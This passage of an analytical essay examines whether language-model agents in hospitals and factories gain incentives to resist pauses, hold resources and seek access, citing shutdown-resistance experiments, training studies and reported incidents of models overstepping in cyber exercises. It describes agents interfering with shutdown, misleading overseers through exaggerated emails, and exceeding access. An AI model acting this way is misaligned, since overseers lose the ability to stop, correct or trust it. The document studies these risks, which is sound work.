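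The last row reverses the incentive. After ten shifts, an update that saves 15 minutes per shift has made up for the delay it caused, so even an agent that only minimizes waits should favor it at the start of the week if it predicts the improvement.

If the goal is to keep the weekly average under 4 hours, the pause makes no difference in an ordinary week, because 3.68 hours meets the target just as well as 3.50. In a busy week, the pause pushes the average over the limit, so the agent again has an incentive to postpone it, at the time when staff are least able to cope without the agent.

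Uncertainty can bring back the incentive to postpone the pause, even in ordinary weeks. If there is a 5% chance that the week will turn out busy, the agent has a 95% chance of meeting the target with the pause and a 100% chance without it. An agent that maximizes its chance of success would still postpone the pause, like Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. An agent that accepts any plan with at least a 90% chance of success would not need to postpone it.

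The hospital could instead make accepting pauses a binding constraint. The agent would then minimize waits only among plans in which it stops when IT tells it to, however much time refusing would save. A penalty for refusing would not guarantee this. If the penalty equals one extra hour on one shift's average, the agent will still postpone the pause, because doing so saves 2.5 hours.

The rule "Stop when IT tells you to" doesn't prohibit the agent from emailing IT to persuade them not to give the instruction. A better rule would also prohibit the agent from influencing that decision, except by answering IT's questions accurately.

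### Spare beds, wider access and a changed target

Holding a bed empty can be good management. A patient who could have the bed now will wait two more hours if the agent holds it. An emergency patient may arrive in that time, and would wait eight hours if no bed were free. Holding the bed reduces expected waiting if the chance of an emergency is above 25%. At 40%, for example, it prevents an average of 3.2 hours of waiting and adds 2 hours.

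The calculation changes if the agent manages only the medical wards and holds a bed that belongs to surgery. At a 10% chance of a medical emergency, the held bed saves medical patients 0.8 hours on average. A surgical patient waits five hours longer, but the agent's score doesn't include those hours. When everyone's waiting is counted, the first reserve still reduces the total wait, while the second adds 4.2 hours on average. The agent's internal reasoning could be identical in both cases, so a hospital that looked only for signs of hoarding in that reasoning might miss the difference.

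A goal of staying under 4 hours gives less reason to hold either bed, since ordinary weeks already meet it. A limit of one held bed per ward would work under any goal, though it might be too low in a bad winter.

Asking for wider access is harmless in many cases. Suppose that seeing which local care homes have vacancies would let the agent arrange some discharges sooner, cutting each shift's average by 12 minutes. Under the minimizing goal, this would reduce the sum of the 14 shift averages by 2.8 hours, and asking takes one email. Staff can weigh the benefit against patients' privacy and say no. The agent's goal doesn't account for privacy, so it would ask for any access that saved even a minute, and would ask again after a refusal if doing so had no downside for that goal. If it instead had a target of 4 hours and the average was already 3.5, it would have little reason to ask.

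The hospital may also change the agent's goal. Suppose managers decide that patients are being moved between wards too often, and tell the agent to minimize moves from Monday. This will raise average waits by 0.3 hours, to 3.8 hours. An agent that judges the change by its present goal of short waits expects a worse result on every shift, so it has an incentive to argue against the change or to give managers figures that make moves look harmless. An agent with a target of 4 hours loses nothing from the change, because average waits of 3.8 hours still meet its target.

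Giving the agent the goal of doing well on whatever target managers have currently set removes its reason to protect the old target, but may give it a reason to prefer an easy one. If the hospital scores the agent by how often it meets the target, its score rises when managers relax the limit from 4 hours to 5. The hospital would also need a rule against the agent lobbying over targets.

In a similar factory example, a scheduling agent produces 100 units on each of 14 shifts, or 70 on a shift when engineers pause it, so one pause reduces the week's output from 1,400 units to 1,370. If the goal is maximum output, postponing the pause gains 30 units. If the goal is to fill an order for 1,350, the agent gains nothing by postponing it, because 1,370 units are enough. Ordering extra steel before a likely shortage is a sensible reserve if the factory counts the storage cost, but booking a shared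 crane all day so that another line can't use it benefits one line at the other's expense. Unlike a hospital, which can't assign beds to patients who haven't arrived, a factory can store what it makes. It could make up the loss by producing about 2.3 extra units on each of the other 13 shifts, which would remove the reason to avoid the pause.

### Interruption as a cost

The pause is one case of a general argument in *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026). If a goal requires an agent to keep running for some time with the same objective, people who can stop or redirect the agent are a risk to that goal. The expected loss is *d* = *vL*, where *v* is the chance that they intervene and *L* is how much intervention would set back the goal. When *L* is positive and everything else stays the same, lowering *v* reduces the expected loss, whatever the goal is.

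In the bed example, *L* is the extra 2.5 hours on one shift. If there is a 20% chance of a pause in any given week, *d* is 0.5 hours. The argument does not rely on any assumption about random goals, because the need to continue comes from the goal itself. This is how Clark answers Gallow's finding that random desires produce no general bias towards survival.

A lower *v* being better doesn't mean that trying to lower it is worthwhile. Clark compares an agent's options by what each would gain over simply accepting the risk:

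Net gain = *q*Δ − *c* − *p*(*d′* − *d*)

Here *q* is the chance that the attempt works, Δ is the part of the loss it avoids if it works, and *c* is the loss added by trying. The attempt provokes an intervention with probability *p*, and that intervention adds a loss of *d′*.

Suppose the bed agent considers emailing IT an exaggerated account of how busy the wards are. The email has a 60% chance of working and, if it works, would avoid 0.4 of the expected 0.5 hours, so the expected gain is 0.24 hours. There is a 10% chance that IT notices. If IT's only response is to go ahead with the pause, *d′* is 2.5 and the expected penalty is 0.1 × 2, or 0.2 hours, which is slightly less than the gain. If IT would instead switch the agent off for 13 shifts, *d′* is 32.5 and the expected penalty is 3.2 hours, far more than the gain. Even a 1% chance of discovery would then make the email a bad choice.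 This deterrent works only if the agent predicts it, and it weakens if the agent becomes good at avoiding discovery.

Clark lists ways other than influence to lower the chance of an override, including becoming indispensable. A hospital's scheduling agent can become indispensable without any plan. If staff stop practicing manual bed assignment, the average wait during a pause might rise from 6 hours to 8, and *L* from 2.5 to 4.5. IT would then hesitate longer before each update. Regular drills without the agent would keep both the wait and *L* down.

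A goal defined by patients' welfare rules out plans that harm patients, but it doesn't necessarily rule out misleading the people who can stop the agent. Clark points out that if a goal counts only users' welfare and the overseers aren't users, misleading the overseers doesn't in itself count as a loss. Here the users are patients, and an overseer such as the IT manager is usually not one of them. A constraint against deceiving any overseer would close this gap, as would a goal that gave weight to the staff's informed control over the agent.

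An agent can make an override less likely without doing anything wrong. IT may postpone an update because the agent accurately reports that 30 patients are waiting, or because the agent has worked well for a year. Clark distinguishes such earned trust from what he calls capture, in which the agent degrades people's information or options. One can tell them apart by asking whether the agent would still have the same influence if the overseers saw the truth. If the agent's email would lose its effect once IT could see the real number of waiting patients on a screen, the email had worked by misleading them.

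### What the argument requires

Clark states that the argument covers only agents that see no corrective value in being overridden. An agent that expects people to catch its mistakes, or to know better than it does what they want, may gain from an interruption. For example, with the update that saves 15 minutes a shift, a pause on the first shift loses 2.5 hours and saves 3.25, so *L* is negative. Even an agent that is certain of its goal can gain in this way if it thinks it sometimes makes errors.

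The argument also doesn't apply to goals that an agent can complete by delegating or by starting a process that no longer needs it. The bed agent could prepare a provisional list for staff to use during the pause. If this cut the average wait on that shift from 6 hours to 4.5, the pause would add 1 hour to the wait instead of 2.5. Leaving a list with staff is very different from leaving a hidden copy of the agent running, even though both reduce the added wait.

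The remaining argument identifies an incentive but does not predict what an agent will do. When no available action yields a net gain, Clark calls the expected loss "a regret, not a plan". A bed-scheduling agent without email or calendar access would be in that position. The net-gain formula also covers only one round, so it misses an agent that first makes discovery less likely and acts later. Memory and a standing goal make that sequence possible.

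### Reasons to expect an agent to accept the pause

All of this assumes that the agent treats "keep waits short" as a number to minimize. A language model receives it as an instruction, and people who give instructions expect the reader to fill in what they leave unsaid. A new bed manager given this instruction wouldn't take it as permission to mislead the IT department. Clark himself notes that Turner, the lead author of the original power-seeking theorems, has argued that trained systems don't in general optimize the reward used to train them. If so, an agent trained on thousands of scheduling tasks may have learned to do what such requests usually mean, rather than to maximize a fixed quantity.

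The mathematical argument about the pause also assumes that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. An agent with incomplete preferences may have no preference between a week with a pause and a week without one, even when waits are shorter without the pause. It then has no reason to give up anything to avoid the pause. Clark accepts that his argument does not cover such agents, and that a leading proposal by Thornley for making AI accept shutdown depends on building them.

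The hospital could also give each task an endpoint by running the bed agent as 14 separate jobs a week, each covering one shift and scored separately. IT could then install the update between jobs without lowering any job's score. A notes file would not change this by itself, because an agent that counts only the current shift gains nothing by leaving its successor advice on how to avoid updates. The protection weakens if the hospital chooses between versions of the agent by weekly averages, since that selection rewards effects that last beyond a shift, as the outer loop did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

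Perhaps the best reason for optimism is that the information that makes the bed agent more worrying than the solver also makes it better informed about what people want. A model that can represent an IT department and predict the effect of a pause almost certainly also has the information that hospitals want their software updated. The solver had neither kind of information. The bed agent can recognize most unwanted plans, so an engineer doesn't have to list every one.

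But recognizing that a plan is unwanted helps only if it affects what the agent chooses. Further training to reduce average waits could weaken that effect, since the score would reward a successful postponement however the agent achieved it. The hospital's wishes can also be unclear. If managers have said that waits matter more than anything, a careful human might well ask IT to hold off until a quieter night. An agent that sends the same honest request and accepts the answer isn't resisting. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise caution that a capable AI need not resist intervention.

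### How long a task can models complete?

Another reason for doubt is that a week of bed management may be too hard for current models. The best-known measurements of long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) estimated in January that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from under 2 hours to over 20. Horizons had grown about sixfold in the previous nine months, or doubled every three and a half months. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty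 and colleagues, 2026) reported new evaluations of public models and described the models' abilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this update added much longer tasks and found some capabilities still improving exponentially.

METR explains that its figure measures a task's difficulty, not how long a model can work alone, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The figure also differs from the horizon in the five conditions, which is how far ahead consequences count. A model could complete a 16-hour programming task without considering anything beyond its end, and a very weak agent could have a goal that covers a year.

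The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

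Software tasks suit AI models better than work on a hospital ward does. Automated tests can show whether code works, which gives developers a clear signal to train on. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, possibly for this reason. Whether a bed assignment was right may be unclear for days, and nobody can observe what would have happened under another one. METR also designs its tasks so that the instructions contain everything a newcomer needs, whereas a bed manager relies on unwritten knowledge, such as which ward sister will take one more patient at the end of a shift. Similarly, a plant operator may know that a certain pump runs hot after cleaning.

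Models also do worse on some kinds of work that a ward requires. METR says that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. At that ratio, a model with a 16-hour horizon on software tasks would have a horizon of about 10 to 24 minutes on such work, though the ratio comes from older models and may have changed. Newsroom America reports that on the newer tasks that call for judgment, METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed useful.

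Tests on everyday work support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's results with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Salman and colleagues tested agents that fully completed 31% and 25% of their tasks.

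A success rate of 50%, or even 80%, is also far too low for a ward. METR notes that some work is worth automating only at 98% or more. If the bed agent made 40 assignments a day, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, it would complete only about 45% of days without an error.

These results are good evidence that a hospital shouldn't yet leave an agent in sole charge of its beds, but much weaker evidence that the agent couldn't avoid a pause. Managing beds for a week takes hundreds of connected decisions, while postponing an update may take one persuasive email, which current models write easily. Requesting more access or putting a hold on an empty bed may be just as simple. An agent that proves too unreliable for the job in trials could still do any of these, so the hospital has to check what the agent's email and calendar permissions allow.

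## Have language-model agents shown convergent behavior on ordinary tasks?

The bed agent's incentive to avoid a pause came from a calculation about waiting times, and a real agent might never act on it. Researchers have tested whether language models act on such incentives by giving them easy tasks and announcing a shutdown before the models could finish.

### A shutdown in the middle of a task

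*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. It comes from Palisade Research, which also ran the robot-dog test. A model in an isolated computer environment has to request a few arithmetic problems one at a time, solve them and submit the answers. Partway through, it receives a notice that its next request will shut the machine down. The model can then allow the shutdown and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown mechanism and continue.

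Several leading models of the time, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism even though their instructions explicitly told them not to. The highest rate that Schlatter and colleagues report is 97% of trials, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. Models differed substantially, and the same model could behave very differently when the wording of the prompt changed.

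Schlatter and colleagues were also surprised to find that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user prompt. Developers usually put standing rules in the system prompt, which the model receives before the user prompt containing the request.

Nothing about the task suggests power or survival, and its horizon is no longer than a short quiz. The task meets the five conditions only because the model works towards a result, learns that a shutdown is coming, has tools that can affect the shutdown, and would not get the result if it complied.

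### Did the models want to finish or to survive?

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind rebuilt the test to find out why models resisted. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each of five versions of the test and counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to request the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. This is stricter than Palisade's measure, which counts only successful interference. A model that first tried to submit its answers early would fail the stricter measure without having sabotaged anything.

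| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts the task, with no advance instruction about it | 7% |
| The same, with an advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| The same, with shutdown given priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the task, with no priority instruction | 100% |

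OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

The model's written reasoning supports the same explanation. In the second version, whenever Gemini failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also wrote that the shutdown notice might be part of the challenge. The researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game may assume that the real puzzle is to get the key anyway. They concluded that the resistance was a misguided attempt to finish the job, and that it pointed to accidents caused by unclear instructions more than to a model with its own agenda.

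The last row of the table is the best evidence for this. After the answers were submitted, shutdown could no longer interfere with the model's task, and the model stopped resisting without any special instruction. The row about replacement is weaker evidence. The priority instruction had already brought compliance to 100%, so it could have overridden a mild preference for survival. Adding the replacement warning to the version with 84% compliance would have been more informative, because a fall in compliance would then have been visible. Google DeepMind accepts that its results don't rule out a mild preference of this kind.

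BlueDot, an organization that runs AI safety courses, published a small replication by one of its participants. o4-mini interfered in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's original setup, compared with 23% in Palisade's own larger sample, and in none of 100 runs with wording modeled on Google DeepMind's. Finding no interference in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and finding none in 1,000 runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

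Palisade's researchers agree that the models were mostly trying to complete the task, and say they never claimed to have found a drive to survive. But they disagree about the remedy, since some models still resisted shutdown when told that the shutdown instruction took precedence over all others. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's clarified wordings in its own environment and found that they worked less well than the wordings it had written itself, so instructions that look equally clear to a person can have different effects.

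Palisade also argues that trying enough wordings will turn up one that removes almost any particular behavior, so it matters how hard researchers had to look. It says resistance appeared in about the second setup it tried. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote their instruction after reading how Gemini had failed, so they might have fitted it too closely to that model. The instruction also worked on two OpenAI models, which counts against this worry, but all three models were doing the same arithmetic quiz.

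### Task-bound subgoals and general drives

A model that tries to stay in operation only to finish its current task would resist a shutdown during the task but not one afterwards, whereas a model with a general drive to stay in operation across tasks might resist both.

One of the Google DeepMind researchers thinks that task-bound reasoning and ordinary instruction-following fully explain the results, so the experiments add no evidence for a general drive. A critic replied that instrumental convergence never required a lasting drive. If a model concludes in each new job that shutdown would keep it from finishing, it will resist shutdown every time, and an observer would see much the same behavior as from a model with a lasting drive.

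The researcher answered that the difference matters for control. If people can set a model's goal in each session and give constraints priority over it, preventing the worst subgoals becomes fairly tractable. That would not work on a model that has its own goal in every session. The critic expected training on long tasks to strengthen instrumental reasoning until such constraints no longer held. The shutdown experiments can't resolve this disagreement, because they used short tasks and models that mostly followed a clear instruction.

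In a plant or a hospital, a subgoal that serves only the current task is enough to cause harm. Suppose a language-model agent supervises a reactor that makes medicine in eight-hour batches. In the seventh hour, an operator suspects a contaminated ingredient and orders a stop, which would destroy the batch. If the agent delays the stop just to finish the batch, the contaminated medicine is as dangerous to patients as it would be if the agent were trying to survive. If the plant runs 1,000 batches a year and operators stop 2% of them partway, the agent would interfere with three of those 20 stops at the 15% rate in the BlueDot replication, which is used here only as an illustration.

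The distinction does help in choosing a remedy. Engineers could install updates between batches, guarantee that another controller will finish the work, or count a properly stopped batch as a completed task. Each change would remove the reason for a task-bound subgoal but wouldn't affect a general drive. Engineers would still need a stop that works at any moment, since operators can't wait until hour eight to stop a contaminated batch. And an agent with a standing goal, like the one that manages beds, has no gap between tasks, so a task-bound subgoal would give it a constant reason to avoid shutdown.

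In simulated case studies from July 2026, Anthropic describes models that acted on their own motivation against a user's instructions, such as to protect another model or to steer a human coworker. Some examples involve altering records, which would be serious in a hospital. In Anthropic's earlier simulations, models resorted to blackmail, and the company has since reported substantial progress in reducing misaligned behavior in those tests. Because researchers built these scenarios to find failures, the results show that such behavior is possible but not how often it would occur in routine work.

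### Convergent reasoning during training

Tests on finished models can't show when in training a tendency appears. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think that its developers had saved throughout training and released. The model first learned to imitate worked examples, then to prefer the better of two answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, programs checked its answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding. If rewarding a model for results encourages convergent subgoals, they should become more common in that stage.

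Each version answered the same 76 written scenarios from InstrumentalEval, a test that covers evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behavior, pretending to be aligned, and deception. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of the tested behavior, and answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as convergent.

| Point in training | Convergent answers out of 76 | Rate |
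|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 | 25% |
| After preference tuning | 29 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22% |
| Final version | 9 | 12% |

Most of the rise came from preference tuning, before reinforcement learning began. The further rise to 46% could be partly chance, since the rate moved between 34% and 41% at the neighboring steps. The later fall is clearer, because between the imitation stage and the final version, the model stopped giving convergent answers in 13 scenarios and started giving them in only three. If changes in either direction had been equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 36% after imitation to 22% at the end.

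Reinforcement learning did not steadily increase convergent reasoning in this model. Alparslan and colleagues suggest this is because a program that checks a mathematics answer gives little direct reward for acquiring resources or staying in operation. Their explanation fits the five conditions. It also means the result is limited evidence about hospitals, where a model trained to keep waiting times low over several weeks would get a very different reward and could gain from postponing a pause or holding spare beds.

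The second judge used by Alparslan and colleagues may do little to confirm their results. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the same answers as GPT-4o, and the two models agreed on 69% of verdicts on average, 55% at the peak and 88% at the end. But GPT-4o left 88% of the final answers unflagged, so a judge that flagged nothing would also agree with it 88% of the time. After imitation, the agreement and the unflagged share are both 75%. At both points, the average gap between the two judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's own average score. These figures would all follow if Gemini gave nearly every answer a zero, in which case the whole curve depends on GPT-4o's scores.

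Answer length may also have affected the scores. The researchers cut every answer off at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, and a reasoning model can easily write more than that before it settles on a plan. If later versions reasoned for longer, more of their answers may have been cut off before they showed a convergent plan.

Scoring a model's text also doesn't show what the model would do. In one scenario, which is fairly close to factory scheduling, the model manages three people on a five-day project. One of them falls ill on the first day, and the boss may replace the model if the project looks likely to fail. The model must write that day's report. Hiding the delay would be an instrumental subgoal, but no real boss reads the report, and the scenario ends after the first day. A model might write a dishonest report because the prompt reads like fiction, or it might write an honest one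 here but mislead a real manager after weeks of work. In another scenario, the model is told to include any steps that people might not notice at once, so a high score there could simply reflect obedience to the prompt. Alparslan and colleagues accept that a convergent answer doesn't establish that the model has a matching goal.

### Unintended actions on real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises that their instructions described as simulations. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 tried to obtain money, a phone number and an email account while trying to reach its assigned target. Agents should seek resources like these if the instrumental convergence argument is right, but the model sought them only for the exercise. Anthropic found no goals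 beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to evade oversight. It attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

Like Gemini in the shutdown test, the models kept reasoning as if their surroundings were part of an exercise. But Anthropic found that this explained less of their behavior than it first appeared to. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 responded more readily and attacked much less often once the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The belief that "this is only a test" may therefore cause misbehavior in one model but only be used to justify it in another.

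Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a separate case, in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute. All these exercises asked a model to attack something, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent that books appointments would overstep. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe as its four.

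Smaller incidents resemble everyday work more closely. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) includes cases in which Claude got around access restrictions to reach data, with minimal real-world impact. A scheduling agent that did the same with patient records would be acquiring a resource for its task. By contrast, Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while it was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on random web pages. The tip brought the model no resources, access or extra time, so it isn't evidence of instrumental convergence.

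### What carries over to plants and hospitals

This research is relevant to language-model agents that hospitals and factories might put in charge of conventional solvers or predictive controllers, though none of the studies tested an agent running a ward or a production line. The findings don't apply to the solvers and controllers themselves, which receive no instructions in words and have no representation of the shutdown.

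Several models interfered with a shutdown when they had an unfinished task, advance notice of the stop and some means of affecting it. A scheduling agent with email and calendar access could easily meet all three conditions, so the same mechanism applies to it. The measured rates of interference don't transfer, because they changed with a few words of instruction and the models named in the shutdown experiments date from 2025. A hospital's records would also show that IT pauses are routine, so an agent would have less reason to mistake one for a puzzle. But an agent that believed patients would suffer during the pause would have a better reason to resist than one that only had arithmetic problems to finish.

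A rule that gives shutdown clear priority is easy to add and probably a good precaution. But a vendor would naturally put it in the system prompt, where Schlatter and colleagues found that models obeyed it less. The vendor would have to test the rule where the agent will receive it, and test it again whenever the underlying model changes. It takes about 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%, and that result applies only to situations like those in the test.

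The rule would also cover only shutdown. The critic of Google DeepMind's analysis doubted that developers could keep adding an instruction for each unwanted subgoal. An agent that always accepted a pause could still hold a bed that another ward needed, or ask a nurse for access that IT had refused.

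## What keeps these systems narrow, and what pushes them to broaden?

Each new permission made the bed agent more worrying, and the hospital could have stopped granting them at any point. Whether real hospitals and factories stop depends on what they gain from a broader system, what it costs to test, and what the law requires.

### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that companies can supply even very advanced AI as a set of services, without building agents with open-ended goals. *AI Services (CAIS)*, a short reference entry on the idea, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's main example is a translation program, which may need a great deal of knowledge about history, chemistry and human motives, but whose task is finished once it has translated the sentence.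 Gathering resources for the longer term would waste computation without improving the translation.

A service can therefore have a very wide model and still fail the conditions on horizon and net gain. Drexler adds that developers who optimize a system for quality and low cost tend to remove planning unrelated to the task. This works only if the unwanted planning is expensive. Writing an email asking IT to postpone an update adds almost nothing to the cost, so pressure to save money would not remove it.

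Larger jobs can be split in the same way. In a hospital, one service could forecast admissions, another could assign beds for a single shift, and a third could draft messages to the wards. Managers would decide which service to run next, and none of the three would score better by preventing managers from pausing it the following week.

Systems that give advice need a further precaution because, as Drexler warns, optimizing advice for its results favors manipulating the person who receives it. Suppose a treatment raises a patient's chance of survival from 70% to 80%, and doctors accept it 60% of the time after an accurate explanation but 90% of the time after an exaggerated one. If developers score the system on actual survival, the accurate explanation gets a score of 76% and the exaggerated one 79%. If they score each recommendation on the survival rate when doctors follow it, both explanations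 get 80%, so exaggerating doesn't raise the score.

Drexler accepts that people will want some systems that plan and act, and he sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a forum post written more than four years after his report, objects that he neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. The post's author had come away from the report picturing a new model trained from scratch for every task in the economy. A service built on a foundation model is narrow only because of its instructions and permissions, which are much easier to change than what the model can represent. A hospital that connects an email account to a service that lists beds can turn it into an agent that lobbies the IT department.

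### Why buyers might prefer agents

Gwern Branwen makes the opposing case in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which contrasts tools, which only give people information, with agents, which act on it. Branwen argues that buyers want the result, and that a person who has to approve each step slows the process down. If the person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that AI companies are building agents because their users want them.

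The time an agent saves varies widely within these industries. In the factory planning task that Korth and colleagues timed, replacing expert planners with agents cut the total time, including the solver's, by about 27% with the fastest solver run and 2% with the slowest. On a busy ward, software might assign a bed in a second and then wait ten minutes for a nurse to approve it. Approval would cause nearly all the delay, so the hospital would have a much stronger reason to remove that step than the factory would to replace its planners.

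Drexler expects pressure to hand over tactical decisions, where reaction time matters, but much less to hand over strategic ones, which have higher stakes and usually allow time for people to evaluate advice. In a hospital, assigning beds on a busy night is a tactical decision, while decisions about postponing a software update or cutting back planned surgery for the winter can wait for a meeting. The hospital could automate the first kind of decision and leave the second to people without losing much speed.

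Gwern's other argument is that a system does better if it can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and when to use outside software. For example, a clinical trial that adapts to its early results can often finish with a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need. In what Gwern calls a trivial proof, agents are at least as good as tools because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, but in medicine, patients could be harmed while it learns.

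Many of Gwern's examples concern choices a system makes within its own computation. A classifier that decides which part of an X-ray to examine more closely is more of an agent in Gwern's sense, but its output is still a probability. The argument for convergence gets stronger only when a system's choices extend to things that people need or control, such as blood tests, beds or its own off switch. Gwern gives good evidence about choices within the computation, but little about how much hospitals would gain from systems whose choices extend further.

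### Shortages, exceptions and links between departments

Staff shortages are one reason to automate more. In the 2026 review *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing*, Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim note that full automation can ease skill shortages on the factory floor. But they also cite surveys in which people keep central roles in supervision and exception handling, even as factories add robots. Maintenance stays expensive partly because a person often has to diagnose the fault.

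The remaining work is therefore the kind that fixed software handles worst. If a supplier delivers the wrong grade of steel, a job-shop solver can't respond until somebody translates the problem into new machine times or a shorter list of jobs. A language-model agent could read the delivery note, check the stock and ask the supplier for a replacement, but it would need access to the purchasing and warehouse systems. Each exception that a factory wants the agent to handle is a reason to give it a broader world model and access to more systems.

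Hospital departments are at least as closely connected. A bed may stay occupied because the patient is waiting for medicine from the pharmacy or a place in a care home, and a program that manages only beds can't speed up either. In *Why Hospitals Need Authority Maps for AI Agents*, Tsipursky (2026) points out that scheduling, discharge and patient messages all affect when and how people receive care, so administrative and clinical work overlap.

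Tsipursky cites a September 2026 survey of 250 US healthcare leaders in which 28% of organizations had AI agents in production and another 44% were testing them. 72% reported that staff had deployed AI tools or agents without formal approval from IT. The survey is small, and respondents may have differed on what counts as an agent, so the exact shares are uncertain. But if the true share is even half of that 72%, many hospitals are acquiring broader systems without anyone having decided that they should.

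### What breadth costs

The main drawback of broadening a system is that it becomes harder to test. Suppose a system takes one of ten possible actions and then stops. Testing each action 300 times takes 3,000 tests. If the system can take five actions in a row, there are 100,000 possible sequences, and testing each one 300 times would take 30 million tests. Developers would test only a sample, which might miss a rare sequence that disables an alarm.

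The results also go out of date. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the underlying model, the prompts, the safeguards and the user interface among the things that can change in a medical tool built on generative AI. Any of these changes could alter how the tool behaves.

Responsibility for those changes also deters manufacturers. The FDA expects a device's manufacturer to evaluate the finished device even if another company supplies the foundation model, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A company that put a general model in an insulin pump would have to answer for updates it didn't make and might not know about in advance. Manufacturers have held back so far, and MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on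 the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

Operators' trust and the quality of existing controllers also favor narrow systems. Operators at Yokkaichi sometimes wanted to stop a controller that moved only two valves, and one that could also change production targets would be harder to trust. Most basic control loops have little need for a broader system, because a PID controller already holds the temperature or level well enough.

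These costs fall mostly on devices and process controllers, which need validation before use. They do much less to keep office software narrow when a department can buy and connect it in an afternoon. Insulin pumps and reactor controls will therefore probably stay narrow longer than programs that schedule patients, staff and orders.

### US rules for medical software

A US law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on January 29, explains which decision support the law excludes. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

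1. It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as X-rays or continuous glucose readings.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

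Software that fails a criterion can still be sold, but it remains a device, so in many cases the manufacturer first needs the FDA's permission. The guidance is not binding and allows some flexibility. For example, if only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that recommends just that option and meets the other criteria.

The last two criteria restrict a system's reach because they leave the decision to a clinician. This restriction is weaker when clinicians accept advice readily, and Sivaraman and colleagues found that the physicians they tested were drawn towards poor recommendations as well as good ones.

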